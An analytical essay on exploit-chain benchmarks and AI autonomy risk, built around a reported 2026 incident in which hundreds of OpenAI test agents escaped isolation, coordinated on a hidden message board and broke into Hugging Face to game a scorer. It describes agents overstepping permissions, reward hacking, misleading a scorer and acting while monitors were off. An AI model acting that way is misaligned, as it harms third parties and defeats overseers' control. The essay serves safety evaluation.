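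Anthropic uses cyber ability as evidence about autonomy risk as well as cyber risk. In its update on Mythos Preview, written under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company notes that the model's skill at software and security makes it better at working around restrictions. It also examined whether the model could keep secrets, reason without leaving a readable trace, and act carefully and decisively when it had an opportunity. In April 2026, it put the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models".

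Self-replication is a core ability in Google DeepMind's threat model of "self-proliferation", and it had a similar role in Anthropic's earlier model of autonomous replication and OpenAI's earlier framework. An AI model could do very well on an exploit test and still fail at self-replication.

### The Hugging Face incident

The best evidence about how exploit skill and autonomy risk interact comes from an accident during ExploitGym runs. In July 2026, OpenAI was using the benchmark to test several models with reduced safeguards. The agents were supposed to have no contact with one another and no internet access. They got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

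Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. An unreleased research model did most of this, though GPT-5.6 Sol took part. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it to the Hugging Face breach the next day.

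The agents were trying to pass their test. They had quickly worked out how to produce ExploitGym's secret strings without exploiting anything, but they had read that the scorer would also check how they got the strings. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions to copy. Either way, they didn't need the attack to pass, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how they got the strings.

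Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) discusses an attack in which AI models used at least three previously unknown flaws across OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. It argues that the details would have been hard to predict, but that earlier results on FrontierCyber, ExploitGym, ExploitBench and AISI's ranges made it foreseeable that models with their safeguards off could manage an attack of this kind.

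This is convincing about the separate skills, although the right benchmarks are easier to pick out in hindsight. The tests may even have understated what the agents could do together. GPT-5.6 Sol, working alone, failed every attempt at AISI's Zero Energy range. At OpenAI, hundreds of agents shared what they found, and METR thinks they reached some milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Hugging Face may also have been an easier target than Zero Energy, and the unreleased model was more capable than Sol.

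### Why the agents attacked

Epoch AI separates the models' choice to attack from their ability to do so, and the benchmarks it cites did not measure that choice. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies four patterns behind the choice. The agents cheated to earn reward, kept going on tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another.

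Most of the dangerous behaviour began in runs on tasks that no model at OpenAI had ever solved. These made up 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. On a scoreboard, the runs on unsolved tasks would appear only as failures.

Training had also made the behaviour more likely. During one training run that contributed to the main model, OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed their surroundings for shortcuts, and some earned reward by doing so. The behaviour also occurred outside security work. In May, an agent assigned to complete a spreadsheet couldn't reach the files it needed, so it tried unsuccessfully to break through the restrictions.

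Many of the agents knew they were exceeding their instructions. One described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another hesitated until a fellow agent told it to go ahead, which it treated as permission. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began and found that over 90% soon joined in, if only briefly. The attempts were far from independent, so the formula for N separate runs understates how widely an attack can spread once one agent starts it.

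Some agents refused, including one that called what it saw on the message board "clearly unethical" and left. Differences in ability probably don't explain these refusals, since most of the agents ran on the same model. An agent's choice probably depended more on what it had read, which task it had and how long it had been working.

OpenAI's follow-up experiment supports the same conclusion. It measured how often a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym, and the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions. Changing these should have made much less difference if the inclination to attack followed directly from the ability to plan. A hundredfold drop still leaves some attacks, however, and OpenAI doesn't report how the rate changes when hundreds of agents can influence one another.

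The agents also had an unusually good opportunity. OpenAI had turned safeguards off to measure how well the models could hack and decide which safeguards they needed. The monitors that read agents' reasoning elsewhere in the company were not running on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This may be optimistic, since the company improved its monitors after studying the incident. Staff had also seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, and they did not stop the run after an alert in June.

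### Other breaches that nobody directed

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In August, Meta disclosed that a model under development had hacked another organisation's system after an outside testing company's mistake gave it internet access. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) describes the Meta case as one of several recent incidents at major AI companies.

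Epoch AI mentions a smaller incident at AISI. A model accidentally given an impossible security challenge tried to get into the systems running the evaluation, which set off an alert. That resembles the start of the Hugging Face incident, but here the alert came while the model was still trying to get in.

METR has counted 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped a test environment or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The count makes it hard to dismiss the Hugging Face incident as an isolated event. It doesn't show how common such behaviour is, though, because nobody knows how many runs had no incident. It also groups together incidents of different severity, since faking a result is much less serious than breaking into a company.

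### Exploit chains as an early warning

One argument for treating exploit chains as an early warning is that agents have used the skills in these tests when they misbehaved. An agent that can't chain exploits might cheat by editing a test file or looking up an answer, but a more capable one can cheat by breaking into another company. OpenAI describes most reward hacks as simple shortcuts, but has seen them become more complex as models improve.

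Success at exploit chains is a warning about how much damage an unsanctioned attempt could do. If one attempt in a hundred succeeded last year and half succeed this year, the risk has risen fiftyfold even if agents are no more inclined to try. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* therefore recommends continuous monitoring of models with advanced hacking skills, such as Claude Mythos, in case they could power fully autonomous cyber agents.

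Chain scores can also give some evidence of persistence. An agent that works for days without giving up will finish more chains, but it will also have more time to try forbidden routes on a task it can't do. OpenAI found that agents became more likely to join the message board as they did more reasoning. Training for persistence may therefore make agents both more capable and more inclined to try forbidden routes, unless the developer also teaches them when to stop.

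80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* calls the incident the first known case in which a company lost control of its AI systems so badly that their actions would have been a serious felony if a human had done them. It was not a full loss of control by the stricter definition in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026), which reserves the term for cases in which regaining control is highly difficult or impossible. OpenAI shut the models down within days of noticing, but it took more than a week to notice that agents had reached the internet again.

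### Exploit chains as a poor proxy

Exploit chains may not reveal much about autonomy risk, mainly because people supply the goal, the attempt is short, and someone other than the agent decides what counts as success.

Mogull (2026) argues in *The Model Did Exactly What We Asked* that the AI was pursuing the objective its makers had given it, not turning on them. The evidence largely supports this account of where the behaviour came from. METR found agents trying to pass a test, and the deception it saw in their reasoning about their records was aimed at an automated scorer, not at people. There was no sign of a long-held plan to gain power.

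But agents that had been supplied with a goal still attacked Hugging Face. Nobody had asked them to, and that is enough to make the attack an example of autonomy risk. Some agents also drifted from that goal and began collecting access and information because it might be useful to the group. Others volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing. An exploit test that records only whether the agent reached the supplied goal would miss both behaviors.

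The objection about short attempts is a little stronger. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply on 12 July, when many runs ended, including those of all the main coordinators METR had identified, so a time limit can evidently interrupt an attack. However, the message board outlasted individual runs, and new agents continued the work of earlier ones. One agent succeeded the agent that had started the board. Activity against OpenAI's own systems continued until 19 July. The group kept related projects going for days even though its members changed, which is closer to the long-term persistence in the threat models than any single run on a cyber range.

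Even so, the agents depended on OpenAI to keep starting new runs and paying for the computing power. They didn't show that they could keep obtaining their own resources for weeks while people tried to stop them. The incident therefore doesn't show that agents have closed the gaps RepliBench found in the later stages of self-replication.

The third objection, about who defines success, is the most serious one for using chain scores to measure autonomy risk. On a range, the agent reaches the target or fails, and the evaluators stop the run either way. Outside a test, much of the risk depends on what the agent does when it can't succeed by permitted means. At OpenAI, some agents kept attacking real systems for days after they had obtained the string they needed to pass, because they were trying to satisfy a check that didn't exist. A good planner with a different inclination would have reported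 that the task was impossible and stopped.

Evaluators could measure this more directly by mixing impossible tasks with possible ones, giving agents an acceptable way to report that they are stuck, and counting how often they exceed their permissions. They would need to repeat the test with different harnesses, time limits and numbers of agents, because these all appear to affect the result. OpenAI is already training its models to recognise broken tasks and stop safely. An agent that got better at this might not finish any more exploit chains, and its score on the usual tests might even fall.
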